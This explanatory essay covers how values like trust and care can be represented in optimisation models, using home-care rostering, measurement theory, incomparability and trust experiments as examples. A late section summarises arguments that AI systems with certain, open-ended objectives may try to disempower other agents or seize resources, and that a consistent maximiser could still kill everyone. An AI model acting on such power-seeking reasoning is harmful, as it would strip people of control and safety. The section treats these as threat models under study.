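# Representing unmeasurable values in optimisation models

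## What an optimisation model requires of a value

An optimisation model consists of a set of possible states, a rule that ranks them and limits on which are reachable, and people use it to pick the highest-ranked reachable state. Economists, engineers and public-service planners rely on such models. Costs and distances come in units, so modelling them raises few questions of principle. Values such as trust, friendship and care are harder to represent. Some writers think a model can represent them like anything else, some think it can contain only a measurable stand-in, and others would keep them out of models. The dispute belongs to ethics and the philosophy of measurement, but it also arises when people draw up staff rosters.

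A home-care agency, for example, sends carers to the homes of old or ill people. Each week it must decide who visits whom, on which day and in what order, and it wants its rosters to preserve trust between carers and clients. Each possible roster is a state, which is one complete way things could be, as the model describes them. A state's features are the aspects that may affect how good it is, such as travel time, wages, or whether a client sees a familiar carer.

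Bauerhenne, Bard and Kolisch (2024), in *Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers*, built a model of this sort and tested it on data from an agency in Texas. Their objective, the function that scores each state, is profit, calculated as revenue from treating patients minus wages and travel costs. They note that seeing the same carer builds trust and contributes to better health, so they make it a constraint, a condition that a state must meet whatever its score. The agency accepts a new patient only if a single carer can make all the visits, and otherwise the patient gets no care from this agency. Trust itself is not in the equations, and "one carer per patient" is a proxy for it, a measurable quantity used in place of the value one cares about.

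Other modellers handle the same proxy more loosely. *Mathematical models and heuristics* resembles a survey of the field, and *Mathematical models and heuristics for the home health care routing and scheduling* (2023) distinguishes full, partial and no continuity of care. In a model based on a provider in New York City, Gong, Geng and colleagues add a penalty for broken continuity to the objective, alongside travel and overtime costs.

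Suppose an agency has three rosters to choose from. In roster A, each client keeps one carer. Roster B saves travel by sending carers to the nearest client, and each client sees two carers. Roster C also gives each client one carer, but it pairs one woman with a carer she fears.

| Roster | Carers each client sees | Profit | Rank by trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | $700 | 1st |
| B | 2 | $780 | 2nd |
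| C | 1 | $710 | 3rd |

If the agency maximises profit alone, it gets B. Adding the one-carer constraint rules out B, so the agency gets C, which earns $10 more than A but is the worst of the three for trust. The woman's fear is an omitted feature because it affects the true value but is not included in the proxy.

### The definition, and an argument about values

Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, define optimisation as choosing an object x from a set M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M, where f is a total order on M. A total order ranks every pair of objects and contains no cycles. Strictly, it also forbids ties between different objects, but optimisation doesn't need this condition, since the agency can take either of two equally good rosters. The definition doesn't list constraints separately. In the standard account, which *Rethinking Optimization* (2025)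 follows, a modeller specifies variables, an objective function, constraints and the space of solutions that the constraints allow. One can read M as that space.

Carissimo and Korecki describe three limits of optimisation. The object limit is that nobody can optimise what they cannot model, and models of open social systems leave out influences that matter. The objective limit is that the user must supply the goal, because optimisation does not help choose one. The process limit is that optimising can change the system or what people want from it.

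Their argument about trust falls under the objective limit. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. To optimise, one must be able to compare alternative states and decide which is better.
2. So the goal has to be quantifiable, and the objective has to give every state a score.
3. Trust, friendship and love may not always be quantifiable, unless the modeller makes them depend on things that are.
4. Whoever wants to optimise therefore risks preferring models that allow it. (They see signs of this in economics, and cite critiques by Mirowski, Bruni and Romer.)
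5. Such a person may then come to understand the whole system through the goal they have set for it, and treat it as an instrument.

The conclusion is about a temptation, and it is compatible with many good models of trust. The "unless" in step 3 matters because it describes what the home-care modellers did.

The move from step 1 to step 2 is the weak point, because comparing states requires only an order, which is less than a quantity in the usual sense. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the standard result for a finite set of options: a function can represent a strict preference exactly when the preference meets two conditions. The first is that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. The second is that if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C. The function's values convey only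 the order, so any transformation that keeps the order represents the preference equally well.

In the example, the trust scores for rosters A, B and C could be 3, 2 and 1, or they could be 100, 7 and 0. If trust is the whole objective, A wins either way, so the order of the rosters is enough. The order is also enough for a constraint such as "no worse for trust than roster B". The choice of scores matters when the agency adds trust to profit. With 3, 2 and 1, roster B wins with a total of 782. With 100, 7 and 0, roster A wins by 800 to 787. Both sets of scores represent the same facts about trust, so those facts don't determine how much profit the agency should give up for it. Step 2 is therefore too strong for a single value, but about right for a value that is added to money.

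### Four senses of "unmeasurable"

Much also depends on what "quantifiable" means in step 3. Carissimo and Korecki define a quantitative description as one that relates objects to a common dimension, with differences that can be measured precisely. This definition combines two ideas. Calling a value "unmeasurable" can mean at least four different things, some of which cause more serious problems for a model than others.

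Sometimes a value goes unmeasured only because people lack a good instrument. Swedish municipalities used to track continuity in home care by counting the different staff a client meets in 14 days. According to Eriksson (2025), in *Fortsätt mäta kontinuiteten i hemtjänsten*, a letter from the head of a pensioners' association to the responsible minister, the average rose from 12 in 2007 to 16 in 2024 for clients with at least two visits a day. The body that published the figure then decided to drop it, citing the workload for municipalities and doubts about the quality of their data. In March 2026 the Swedish government, in *Uppdrag till Socialstyrelsen att utveckla mått för att kunna följa personalkontinuitet* (2026), ordered its National Board of Health and Welfare to develop a replacement, with a first report due on 16 December 2026. The number of carers is clearly a quantity, though counting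 it reliably takes work. Trust might be similar but harder to measure. Realists about measurement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes them, hold that some quantities have definite values whether or not anyone measures them. If trust is one of these, the remedy is a better instrument, and step 3 describes a temporary problem.

A different complaint is that the value has no common scale with other goods. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives "lack a common measure" as the basic meaning of "incommensurable", and warns that philosophers use the word for a jumble of related ideas. The philosopher Joseph Raz has a well-known example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*: someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Raz thinks the usual indignation does not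 come from a belief that companionship is worth more than the money. On his view, refusing to set the two against each other is part of what makes a person capable of companionship at all. Ruth Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. Even if Raz is right, the point concerns exchange rates. An agency could have an excellent measure of trust and still have no answer to how many dollars a unit of it is worth. Gong and colleagues' penalty for broken continuity supplies such a rate, and one can ask what, if anything, makes it the correct one. (Whether two options can fail to be comparable at all, with neither better and the two not equally good, is a further question.)

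Measuring something can also change it. Carissimo and Korecki imagine looking for the heaviest fish in an aquarium by lifting each one onto a scale. Some fish defecate in alarm and others eat from stress, so weighing them changes their weights. Weight itself is easy to measure, so the problem comes entirely from the act of measuring. A real case is home care in the United States, where Medicaid programmes require carers to log visits through apps, often with location tracking. Mateescu, in *Electronic Visit Verification*, finds that this surveillance erodes support that disabled and older people depend on. OnLabor's *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients* cites a 2020 survey in which clients reported leaving home less often, for fear of breaching the zone within which the carer must clock in and out. Mateescu drew on interviews with advocates, activists and twenty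 workers and clients, which is enough to show that the harm occurs but not how common it is. The visit records may be accurate even while the surveillance harms the client's freedom and relationship with the carer, which the app does not record.

Finally, the thing may not be a quantity. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 7 to 8, and a mineral at 8 is not twice as hard as one at 4. Psychologists and physicists argued for nearly a century over whether sensations are like this. In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed measuring their intensity by counting just noticeable differences. The physicist Norman Campbell objected that sensations can't be laid end to end like rods, so a consistent order doesn't justify adding them or taking their ratios. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens thought any consistent, rule-governed assignment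 of numbers counted as measurement. Campbell accepted that sensations can be ordered, and an order is enough for an optimisation model when trust is the only thing in the objective. His objection does count against averaging trust across clients or adding it to profit.

The history of temperature gives some reason for caution about calling a value unmeasurable. Aristotle listed hotness with justice among the qualities, which he contrasted with quantities such as length and time. People later built thermometers and developed a temperature scale with a true zero. It is not obvious whether trust is more like hotness or justice.

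### Representing without measuring

Measuring is an activity in which people interact with a thing to get a number. Representation, as used here, is a relation between a function and a ranking of states. A function represents a ranking if, for every pair of states, it gives the higher number to the higher-ranked one. This can be true even if nobody ever calculates any of the function's values.

Economists and philosophers rely on this when they use representation theorems, proofs that a ranking with certain properties can be expressed by numbers. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences among gambles. It assumes that a person can rank every pair of gambles without going in circles, that mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison never reverses the ranking, and that no gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. Under these conditions,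 there is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild quotes the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage as saying that people need only behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utility". Lopez-Wild treats the question of when an algorithm could compute the utility function separately.

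A function can rank every state correctly and still be impossible to compute. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives an example. You have a button and unlimited time. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. Each possible history is an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. The function ranks every history that contains a 1 above the history that is all zeros. But a program reading the all-zero string can never stop and answer −10, because after any finite number of zeros a 1 might still come. The example proves that ranking states correctly and being computable are separate requirements, although a critical reviewer of Demski's essay doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and home-care agencies plan for finite periods.

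In practice, a value can be well defined without being observable when the model needs it. For example, a model could rank rosters by how many clients would tell their carer about a fall that they would hide from a stranger. This gives each roster a whole number that is arguably closer to trust than a count of carers is. The arithmetic is trivial, but nobody can observe the number before the roster has run, and perhaps not afterwards either.

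The number of possible rosters is another obstacle. There are nearly ten million ways to assign one of five carers to each of ten clients, even before days or routes are considered. Bauerhenne and colleagues can handle large numbers of rosters because their problem splits into smaller ones for each carer and then for each day. If a manager can judge a roster's effect on trust only by looking at the whole roster, the problem may not split this way, even though the ranking exists.

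Representation theorems also assume that the options are already ranked, so they cannot help a manager who does not know which of two rosters is better for trust.

### Whether such values can be represented

Sceptics can object to scoring values even when the measurement is good. If Raz is right, part of being a friend or a spouse is refusing to trade the relationship against other things, so even a precise score that permits the trade describes something else. *Culture in the Code* (2026), an anthropological critique of the assumptions behind AI, similarly argues that the failure comes less from imprecision than from turning a well-specified value into a target, which leaves less room for the original value. This is close to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once it becomes a target. On this account, many human values depend on context and relationships,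 and pushing them towards a maximum takes them past the right amount. A carer who visits daily because the roster maximises a trust score may be giving the client something different from the trust the agency set out to protect.

Defenders of representation can point out that the agency has to post some roster by Monday, and that whoever chooses A over B accepts $80 less for the sake of something. If that person's choices are consistent across all the available rosters, a function that represents them exists, even if nobody writes it down. Some philosophers add that options only seem incomparable because we know too little about them. The argument does not require trust to come in units, or the carer to think about scores while working. An agency that leaves trust out of the model still trades it away, because maximising profit with no constraint on continuity leads it to choose roster B.

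## Deciding whether the value can be ordered at all

Before anyone can score rosters by trust, they need to be able to rank them by trust. A ranking of finitely many rosters can be turned into scores if it is complete and transitive. Complete means that of any two rosters, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Each roster's score is the number of rosters it is at least as good as, counting itself. A better roster then always gets a higher score, and equally good rosters get the same score.

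This scoring proves the representation theorem for finite sets, and it works for any value. With infinitely many states, the ranking needs a further property. The economist Gerard Debreu proved in the 1950s that a continuous ranking is enough if the features vary continuously, as hours and wages do. A ranking is continuous if, whenever A is better than B, every state close enough to A is also better than B, and A is better than every state close enough to B.

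These theorems show that anyone with consistent preferences is already maximising some function, but Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this gives very little guidance on what to maximise. An agency that ranked rosters by how frightened its clients would be, with the most frightening first, would satisfy both conditions. Neth points out that an AI system known to obey the axioms could still kill everyone. An agent that maximises a bad proxy obeys them too, since it is still maximising some function.

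Neth thinks having the system learn people's preferences instead would be no easier than constructing a proxy, because under the theorems' conditions, learning someone's preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function. The theorems show that a consistent ranking by trust is no harder to write as numbers than a consistent ranking by cost, but not that the ranking is good or that anybody has it.

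### A ranking that no function can represent

Some people would say that care comes first. On the strict version of this view, even the smallest gain in care outweighs any gain in output, and output matters only when comparing states with exactly the same care. This ranking is called lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. It is complete and transitive, but Debreu showed in 1954 that no assignment of real numbers can represent it if both features vary continuously.

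To prove this, suppose that some function u represents the ranking of states (care, output), where care and output can each take any value from 0 to 1.

1. For each level of care c, the state (c, 1) is better than (c, 0), so u(c, 1) is greater than u(c, 0). Every gap between two real numbers contains a fraction, so pick a fraction from this gap.
2. If d is a higher level of care than c, then even (d, 0) is better than (c, 1). The whole gap for d therefore lies above the gap for c, and the two levels have different fractions.
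3. So every level of care has its own fraction. But one can list all the fractions in a sequence, and one can't list all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so u doesn't exist.

The missing property is continuity. The state (0.5, 1) is better than (0.5, 0), but lowering its care to 0.4999 makes it worse.

Modellers can avoid the problem by recording care in steps. Suppose an agency rates care from 0 to 10 in whole points, and its weekly profit is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 999. The score 1000 × care + profit then represents the lexical ranking exactly. A roster with care 6 and no profit gets 6000, while one with care 5 and a profit of $999 gets 5999. Computers store numbers to finitely many digits, so Debreu's result doesn't prevent a working model from using a lexical ranking.

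The size of the steps matters, though. If the agency records care to a tenth of a point, a difference of 0.1 outweighs any amount of profit, but if it rounds to whole points, the same difference usually disappears. With very fine steps, exact ties in care become so rare that output hardly ever counts. Few people who say care comes first are likely to mean that.

Another option is to keep care continuous but stop using a single real number. In 1960, the economist John Chipman showed that an ordered list of functions can represent any such preference, with two states ranked by the first function that gives them different values. Rizza discusses utility functions whose values come from number systems without the Archimedean property. In these systems, some quantities are so small that no finite number of them adds up to certain larger ones, so output can count for something without ever outweighing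 care. Debreu's theorem is therefore a fact about the real numbers and gives no reason to doubt that care and output can be ordered.

### Writing duties as rankings

Many moral views are about what a person must do, and only indirectly about which outcomes are better. Philosophers "consequentialise" such a view when they rewrite it as a ranking of outcomes, so that the right act is always the one with the best outcome.

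Suppose a carer has promised to visit a client on Friday, but breaking her promise would free two colleagues to keep similar ones. Many people think she should keep hers anyway. A ranking that counts broken promises favours breaking it, because one is fewer than two. To favour keeping it, the ranking must put "I break my promise" below "two colleagues break theirs". Each colleague needs a different ranking, which gives this priority to their own promise. A roster model with one objective for the whole agency can't include all three rankings.

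The rewriting also needs detailed states. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) argues that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. A state would then have to include who decided what, and how. A modeller can include all this, but the set of states grows quickly.

Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some moral theories can't be treated this way. Brown's definition of consequentialism requires everyone to have the same ranking, which excludes the carer's view of her promise. It also rules out dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. In *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Someone might hold that she does wrong whatever she does. But a complete ranking of the three outcomes has a best one, or a tie for best,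 so a theory on which the best available act is right implies that at least one of her options is right.

Without Brown's requirements, consequentialising becomes much easier, but a ranking made to fit a set of verdicts gives no more guidance than the verdicts did. Neth's paper allows the true utility function to include fairness and justice in this way, because it neither defends consequentialism nor assumes that anyone can write the function down. A modeller who has to write it down must already know what a promise requires in each state.

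### Arguments that some options are incomparable

Completeness is the condition that philosophers most often doubt. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The best-known argument that such pairs exist is the small-improvement argument, which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already put forward in the 1950s as an argument about preferences. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a career as a corporate lawyer and a career as a philosopher:

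1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the original careers are not equally good either. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other.

As long as the three judgements are correct, the argument works even if the careers share a common unit and there is an excellent measure of everything that matters in them. No single score can reproduce the judgements, because Statement 1 requires the two original careers to have the same score, and any increase for the legal career would then put it ahead.

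Other arguments start from the nature of particular values. Raz, for example, holds that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being capable of companionship. If companionship outranked money, people who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and Raz denies that they are. His view is plausible for friends and spouses, but its implications are less clear for someone planning rosters, who isn't a party to the relationships and may have to decide how much to spend on protecting them. Even if friendship requires believing that companionship and money can't be compared, that belief could be false.

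Elizabeth Anderson bases her argument on the different ways people value things. On her account, to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and a comparison of two goods has no truth value if it serves no practical purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of case where a comparison serves no such purpose. Ranking every work of art by its aesthetic worth would be pointless. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim rather than compare the options. And some goods have such different roles in deliberation that comparing them directly is incoherent. Anderson imagines someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She thinks this person should ask what they owe to each, rather than which is worth more.

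Chang replies that people sometimes need to make the kind of comparison Anderson calls pointless, that few choices are like the Sunday afternoon, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing a valuable property. The first reply matters most to a home-care agency. Its managers must divide limited hours between more visits and more familiar carers, so they have an obvious practical reason to compare the two. Anderson could still say that the managers should think about what they owe each client. But when the agency can't meet all its obligations, they will have to compare those too.

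### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Some people reject the small-improvement argument because one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, even if people can't tell which. Chang responds with an example about taste. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You know how the drinks taste to you, so it's odd to insist that one must taste better in a way you can't detect.

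A sceptic can accept this for drinks and reject it for careers, so Chang adds a version that doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. Take two very different options, X and Y, such that adding enough money to X makes it better than Y and removing enough makes it worse. Suppose a difference of one dollar can never change X from worse than Y to better than Y. Then there is some amount at which X is neither better nor worse. If X were exactly as good as Y at that amount, adding 50 cents would make it better and removing 50 cents would make it worse. Those two versions of X differ by one dollar, which contradicts the supposition.

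Ignorance is a more serious possibility for rosters than for drinks. A manager who can't decide whether two familiar carers are better than one may not know how the clients would react. But if the manager would still be torn after learning how each client would feel, how many visits each would get and what everything would cost, ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the indecision. There might still be a true ranking that nobody can discover, but the sceptic needs some other reason to believe in it.

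A different reply is that "better" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. John Broome argues that this vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument uses a "collapsing principle". Roughly, if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Several philosophers have produced counterexamples to the principle. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on Broome's argument, and presents a formal model that allows both vagueness and incomparability.

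Chang raises a further problem for the vagueness view. We can settle whether a borderline bald man is bald by stipulating that he counts as bald, but if we stipulate that the legal career counts as better, the question of how the careers compare seems to remain. Broome's supporters can answer that people argue longer about "better" because more depends on the word.

Chang thinks hard cases can involve a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo weren't equally creative, and neither was more creative than the other. Imagine a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, because he was clearly more creative. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair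 into an incomparable one, so she works back up the series and concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", much as someone might remove one grain at a time from a heap and conclude that a single grain is still a heap.

Chang thinks a justified choice requires some positive relation between the options, so parity matters for rational choice. But parity doesn't help a modeller who wants a single score. For any two real numbers, either one is greater or they are equal, so two scores can't be on a par. Chang notes that if "better than", "worse than" and "equally good" don't cover every case, it is unclear how standard utility functions could adequately model rational preferences.

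### Using two functions

Rabinowicz, a philosopher who works on value relations, observes that where single numbers fail, a more complex representation might still work, such as a list of numbers for each item. For example, let x be the amount of care a roster delivers and y its score for trust, and suppose two managers disagree about how much trust should count. One uses u1 = x + y, and the other uses u2 = x + 3y.

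| Roster | x | y | u1 | u2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| P, improved | 10.5 | 2 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 10 | 18 |

One roster counts as better than another exactly when both functions score it higher. The improved P is then better than P, but neither version of P is better or worse than Q, because u1 scores both versions above Q and u2 scores both below it. The pair of functions therefore reproduces all the judgements in the small-improvement argument, which no single function can do. The pair also gives definite answers in other cases. For example, if the agency raised x in roster P above 12, both functions would score P higher than Q.

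A modeller can often start work before philosophers agree on why the choice is hard, because the same arithmetic suits more than one account. If P and Q are incomparable, the two functions together describe how they are related. If "better" is vague, each function is one acceptable way of making it precise. If there is a true ranking that nobody knows, the functions are candidates for it, and the modeller can attach probabilities to them.

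Somebody still has to choose which functions to include. P beats Q whenever the weight on trust is below 2, so a set of functions with weights from 1 to 1.9 settles the choice, but a set with weights from 1 to 3 does not. If the set includes every positive weight, one roster beats another only when it is at least as good on both features and better on one, which leaves many choices open. The functions also assume that every point of trust represents the same amount, which merely ranking the rosters by trust doesn't justify.

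### Choosing without a complete ranking

The agency can't run both P and Q, so it has to choose one even though neither is better. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Neither P nor Q is optimal, but both are maximal. A third roster R, with x = 5 and y = 1, scores lower than P and Q on both functions, so it is not maximal and the agency can reject it. Sen points out that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging, and on his account they can reasonably pick a maximal option.

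A finite set of options always has a maximal one if "better than" never forms a cycle, even if some pairs can't be compared. If you start with any option and keep moving to a better one, you can't return to an option you have left. You must therefore eventually stop, and no option is better than the one where you stop.

Carissimo and Korecki require a total order, which is the usual mathematical practice but is more than you need to make a choice. A value that doesn't put all the available rosters in order can still rule out most of them. They recognise that several goals need a different notion of optimality, and give the example of a customer who refuses to compare apples with oranges. But they then describe him as indifferent between all the affordable combinations that can't be improved in one fruit without losing some of the other, and refusing to compare is different from being indifferent.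 If he were indifferent between ten apples and five of each fruit, he would have to prefer six apples and five oranges to ten apples. A customer who refuses to compare the fruits has no reason to have that preference.

A well-known objection to accepting any maximal option is that a series of permissible switches can leave the agency worse off. Suppose the agency runs the improved version of P and switches to Q, which is permissible because neither is better. Later it switches from Q to the original P, which is permissible for the same reason, and ends up with a worse roster than it started with. Broome answers that someone who has chosen one option over another should stick to that choice or else disown it. Chang thinks that a person can create new reasons by committing to one of two options that are on a par. A manager could adopt the simpler rule of never switching to a roster that is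 worse than one the agency has already given up. This requires a record of past choices, which a model that scores each roster separately does not keep.

The philosopher Caspar Hare raised another puzzle, about risk. Let Q+ be a version of Q with x raised to 6.5. One plan leads to the improved P if a coin lands heads and to Q+ if it lands tails. The other leads to Q on heads and to the original P on tails. However the coin lands, neither plan gives a better result than the other. But both plans give an even chance of each roster, and the first always gives the improved version, so Hare thinks one should take it. Averaged over the coin toss, the first plan scores 11.5 against 11 on u1, and 17.5 against 17 on u2. It scores higher on both functions, so using a set of functions and averaging each one supports Hare's answer.

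### Partial orders as objectives for AI systems

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have totally ordered objectives. The examples include autonomous weapons, and software that divides doctors' time between patients. Eckersley begins with proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain attractive conditions.

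One of these proofs uses four conditions. The first is that some population A of equally and extremely happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living. Population B consists of the people in A, made slightly happier, and many others whose lives are barely worth living. By the second condition, B is not worse than A. Population C is the same size as B, but everyone in it has the same welfare, which is only slightly higher than that of the people added in B. By the third condition, C is at least as good as B, provided that enough people were added. Population D is C with everyone a little better off, so by the fourth condition it is better than C. But the lives in D are still barely worth living, so by the first condition A is at least as good as D, and the ranking is circular.

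Eckersley treats such a circle as evidence of uncertainty, and describes two ways to put the uncertainty into an objective. The first is a partial order, which leaves some pairs undecided. At least two of the four steps must be undecided, because if only one is, the other three together imply an answer to it. The second is to give probabilities to different complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%. At least one condition therefore has a 25% chance or more of being false under the true ranking. For a circle with n + 1 steps, at least one condition has a chance of 1/(n + 1) or more of being violated, whatever probabilities are chosen.

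The main difficulty is deciding what a system should do when its objective doesn't identify a best option. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, treating the options as equal or doing research to break the tie, and admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing often has consequences of its own. If the home-care agency posts no roster, for example, nobody gets a visit. A system that estimates how likely each action is to be best can follow a more exact rule, such as taking the most likely one if it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision.

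Eckersley also makes two conjectures about powerful AI systems. The first is that systems with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower other agents, because those agents might interfere. The second is that systems with uncertain objectives will not do so unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The paper doesn't prove either conjecture, and the second looks doubtful for some kinds of uncertainty. A system that used u1 and u2 would be unsure how much trust matters, but both functions increase with x. If seizing control of other people's resources raised x and left y unchanged, it would increase both functions, so the system would have no uncertainty about that act.

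## Finding a measure of trust or care

The functions u1 and u2 took each roster's trust score as given. To get such a score, an agency needs some idea of what trust is and something observable that rises and falls with it.

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains the difference by motive. Someone who trusts you relies on you to act out of goodwill towards them, not from fear or by accident. A client trusts her carer if she expects the carer to turn up out of concern for her, but is only relying on the carer if she expects it because the agency docks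 pay for missed visits.

Relying on goodwill may not be enough for trust. The philosopher Zac Cogley points out that a swindler like Bernie Madoff could rely on his victims' goodwill without trusting them. Philosophers often use feelings of betrayal as a test for trust instead, but an agency would learn about those feelings only after something had gone wrong.

Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, describe trust as a combination of belief, feeling and will. People can report their belief that someone is kind and competent. The will can show in actions, such as giving a carer a key, although a client with no other way of getting help may hand over the key without trusting anyone. The feeling is harder to detect because people notice it most when it is missing, as when they walk from a safe neighbourhood into a tense one. Clients' answers are not a reliable measure of the carer's goodwill, because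 clients can be wrong about it.

In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases, each with its own virtue: noticing a need (attentiveness), taking responsibility for it (responsibility), doing the work of meeting it (competence), and seeing how the person responds (responsiveness). The work leaves the most records, such as visits made and minutes spent. Noticing leaves few, because a carer who sees that a client has stopped eating may have nothing to log. Usually only the client can report whether the care met the need.

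### Asking people whether they trust

Since 1972, interviewers for the General Social Survey in the United States have asked people to choose between two views: that "most people can be trusted", or that it pays to be as wary of others as possible. Between 1972 and 1996, about 40% of Americans chose the trusting answer. The World Values Survey includes the same question in many other countries.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, surveys people about their trust in institutions. In its latest survey, run in 33 member countries and mostly in late 2025, people rated their trust in the national government from 0 to 10. *Drivers of trust over time* (OECD, 2026) reports that 40% answered 6 or more, 43% answered 4 or less, and 15% chose 5. In the countries with data from all three rounds, the share answering 6 or more was 43.2%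 in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025.

The OECD defines trust as someone's belief that other people or institutions will live up to their "expectation of positive behaviour". This covers only the belief in Baier's account and omits goodwill, so it would also fit a client who relies on the threat of docked pay. Survey answers also depend on what people expect. The OECD says a perception survey captures how people receive government action compared with their expectations, so two people who get identical treatment can give different answers, and both can be right about their own trust.

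### Trust games

Economists often prefer to watch what people do when money is at stake. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1995. It works like this:

1. The experimenters give two anonymous players $10 each.
2. The first player passes any part of the $10 to the second, and the experimenters triple it.
3. The second player returns any part of the tripled money, or none.

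If the first player passes $5, the second receives $15. If the second then returns $7, the first player ends up with $12 and the second with $18, so both gain. But if both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the second would return nothing, so the first would pass nothing. They play only once, and neither the other player nor the experimenters can tell who made which choice, so nobody can build a reputation or threaten revenge.

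EconPort's online handbook entry *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that 30 of the 32 first players passed something, and that the average was $5.16. They got back $4.66 on average, a loss of 50 cents. Returns varied widely. Among the 28 second players whose partners had passed more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and 12 returned more than their partner had passed. The experimenters then showed these results to a new group before it played. First players in that group passed slightly more, $5.36 on average, and got back an average of $6.46.

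Researchers usually treat the amount passed as the measure of trust and the amount returned as the measure of trustworthiness, but people may pass money for other reasons. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) compared the game with a version in which the second player can't return anything, so trust that the money will be paid back can't be a reason to pass it. First players passed less than in the ordinary game but still passed some, which suggests that the amount reflects both trust and generosity. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) found the same among Americans recruited online. It didn't replicate Cox's finding that second players returned less when the money reached them automatically. The amount returned may therefore reflect general kindness as much as a response to being trusted.

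It is also common for first players to lose money on average. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, cite many studies with this result and conclude that first players would keep making bad investments if they saw the game purely as a way to invest.

The rules also affect the amounts. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 versions of the experiment, with more than 23,000 participants. First players passed less when the experimenters paid only a random selection of participants or when the partner was simulated. Second players returned less when the experimenters multiplied the money by a smaller number. An agency couldn't compare two groups of clients who had played under different rules, and the dollars passed aren't a price for trust in any case.

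One variant comes close to Baier's distinction. In 2004, Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how likely a good outcome would have to be before they took a risk. People demanded better odds when another person would decide the outcome than when chance would. The money at stake was the same, so they seem to have wanted compensation for the possibility of betrayal. People who merely relied on their partners, as they might on a machine, would have no reason to demand better odds.

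### Whether the two measures agree

If the survey question and the game both measure trust, people who say that most people can be trusted should pass more money. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) tested this with Harvard undergraduates. First, 258 students answered a survey, and three to four weeks later 196 of them took part in experiments. One was a trust game in which the partners met beforehand, the first player had $15, and the experimenters doubled whatever the first player passed.

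Students who gave the trusting answer passed only 22 cents more than the others. The standard error was $1.02, so the data are compatible with anything from about $1.80 less to $2.20 more. The game was also a poor measure of differences between people, because 71% of first players passed the full $15. The study therefore gives no evidence that the question predicts trusting behaviour, but a modest link remains possible.

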